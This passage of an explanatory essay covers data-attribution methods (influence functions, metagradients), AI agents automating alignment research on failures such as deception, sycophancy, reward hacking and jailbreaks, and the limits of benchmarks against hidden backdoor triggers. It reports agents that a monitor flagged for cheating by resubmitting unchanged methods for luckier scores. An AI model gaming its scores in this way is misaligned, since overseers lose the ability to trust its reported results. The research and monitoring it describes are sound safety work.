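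So the formula is exact for very small changes near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Networks rarely meet these conditions. In the two-weight model, the loss at a = b = 1.73 has curvature 24 in one direction and 0 along the valley, so its Hessian has no inverse. Large networks also have directions of negative curvature, and their developers stop training before the slopes reach zero. A common fix is to add a positive number to the curvature in every direction, but the result then depends on that number.

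In 2020, Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of a model that size has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used an approximation built from much smaller matrices. They found that in larger models, the most influential training texts had a more abstract connection to the prompt. A text's influence also dropped to almost zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning experiments in 2023. Models that had learned "A is B" could not answer questions that required "B is A".

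That agreement is encouraging, but it concerns a general pattern rather than the effect of particular examples. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. The researchers attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning runs that may not have converged, and changes in the weights that need not produce matching changes in behaviour. It seems best to treat these estimates as suggestions about which examples to remove in a real experiment.

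### Differentiating the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the metagradient, which is the slope of the final result of training with respect to the weight of each training example. The chain rule can give this slope because a training run is a long chain of simple steps. The method does not assume that training has reached a minimum.

Suppose that the one-weight model starts at w = 0, trains on both examples with η = 0.1, and stops after two steps. If s is the weight of the second example, each step is

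w ← w − 0.1[(4w − 12) + s(w − 2)]

With s = 1, the run goes from 0 to 1.4 to 2.1. Differentiating both steps gives a slope of 0.16 with respect to s, so the metagradient predicts that without the second example the run would end at 1.94. It actually ends at 1.92. The influence function, applied at w = 2.1, predicts 2.12, a change in the wrong direction. It estimates the example's effect on a run that has converged, but in this run w is still rising and both examples are pushing it up.

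*MAGIC* reports predictions of how a model's outputs change with its training data that are nearly exact by the field's standard measures. One metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the examples, but each new question about the model's behaviour needs another pass back through the entire training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many questions together.

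This is one case where the simplicity of the training rule directly helps to explain behaviour, because a computer can differentiate every step. However, the resulting derivative describes only small changes to one run. It will not predict what happens if leaving out some data makes the network learn a different algorithm. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because removing one episode also changes the episodes that follow. That makes it uncertain how much the method could have helped Anthropic find the origin of Mythos 5's reckless reasoning.

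### Trying many changes and measuring the result

Developers can also improve a model's behaviour without knowing its cause. They change the training, measure what happens and keep what works. Inoculation prompting, for instance, was useful before anyone could fully explain it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports handing this trial and error to AI agents.

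The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. They paired each failure with its own open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work and the results so far, propose a method, and write it up before seeing any of that method's results. It would then train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

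The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half of that gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of another scores 30%, and one that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods helped with almost every failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Sycophancy was harder, and the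 complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs.

The comparison with people is uneven because the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods are measured with a typical error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 5 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues point out this bias and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

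In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than itself. It could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its set of about 2,400 examples brought the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising for those same conversations, so the score may overstate how much the model improved elsewhere.

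A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Failures that nobody measures

An agent can only reduce failures that appear in its score. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A test with 1,000 conversations will miss it 99% of the time, so the score will usually be the same whether or not a new method removes the problem. Finding no failures in 1,000 conversations shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have about 30,000 failures daily.

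Other failures have no test because nobody has thought of them. Anthropic had never tested the combination of circumstances that led to the 2026 break-ins. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of models from those of earlier generations. They expect slower progress on failures that emerge only over days of work, because an agent cannot test hundreds of ideas if each trial takes days.

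*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how alignment research could leave developers confident in an unsafe model even if the agents doing the research are honest. Much of this research involves judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a set of tests is good enough to justify releasing a model. If people and agents overlook the same kind of mistake, the research can look convincing and still be wrong. A fixed benchmark avoids some of this problem, but choosing the benchmark is also a judgement that is hard to check.

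### What a theory of training could add

Simon and colleagues list "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among the goals of learning mechanics. They argue that some regulation of AI will probably be necessary, and that a technology nobody can describe clearly is difficult to regulate. But their theory mainly concerns aggregate quantities, and they favour accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees, so the theory suits some safety questions much better than others.

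| Question | Kind of question | Main tool today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will this run stay stable at a higher learning rate? | Aggregate | Sharpness measurements, transfer from smaller models |
| What loss will a larger model reach? | Aggregate | Scaling laws |
| How often does the model agree with users who are wrong? | Average over chosen prompts | Benchmarks |
| Can any tiny change to this photograph alter its label? | Particular and fully specified | Verification |
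| Does some unknown phrase trigger hidden behaviour? | Particular and unspecified | No general method |

A theory of averages could answer the first two questions, and perhaps the third if it covered the data as well as the training, but it could not answer the last. Even the sudden gain in arithmetic described earlier barely changes the overall loss, and a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens would change it far too little to show up in any forecast. Such a theory might therefore be more useful to regulators who want to limit the overall capability of models than to testers looking for a backdoor.

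Theory can still help with particular behaviours when a result holds for all of them at once. Verification, data attribution and automated search all need someone to state the behaviour first, but the one-step calculation for subliminal learning applies to whatever the teacher has learned, including traits that nobody has noticed. It gives developers a reason not to train a model on the outputs of a suspect model that shares its starting weights. Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that different starting weights greatly weaken the transfer but do not always prevent it.
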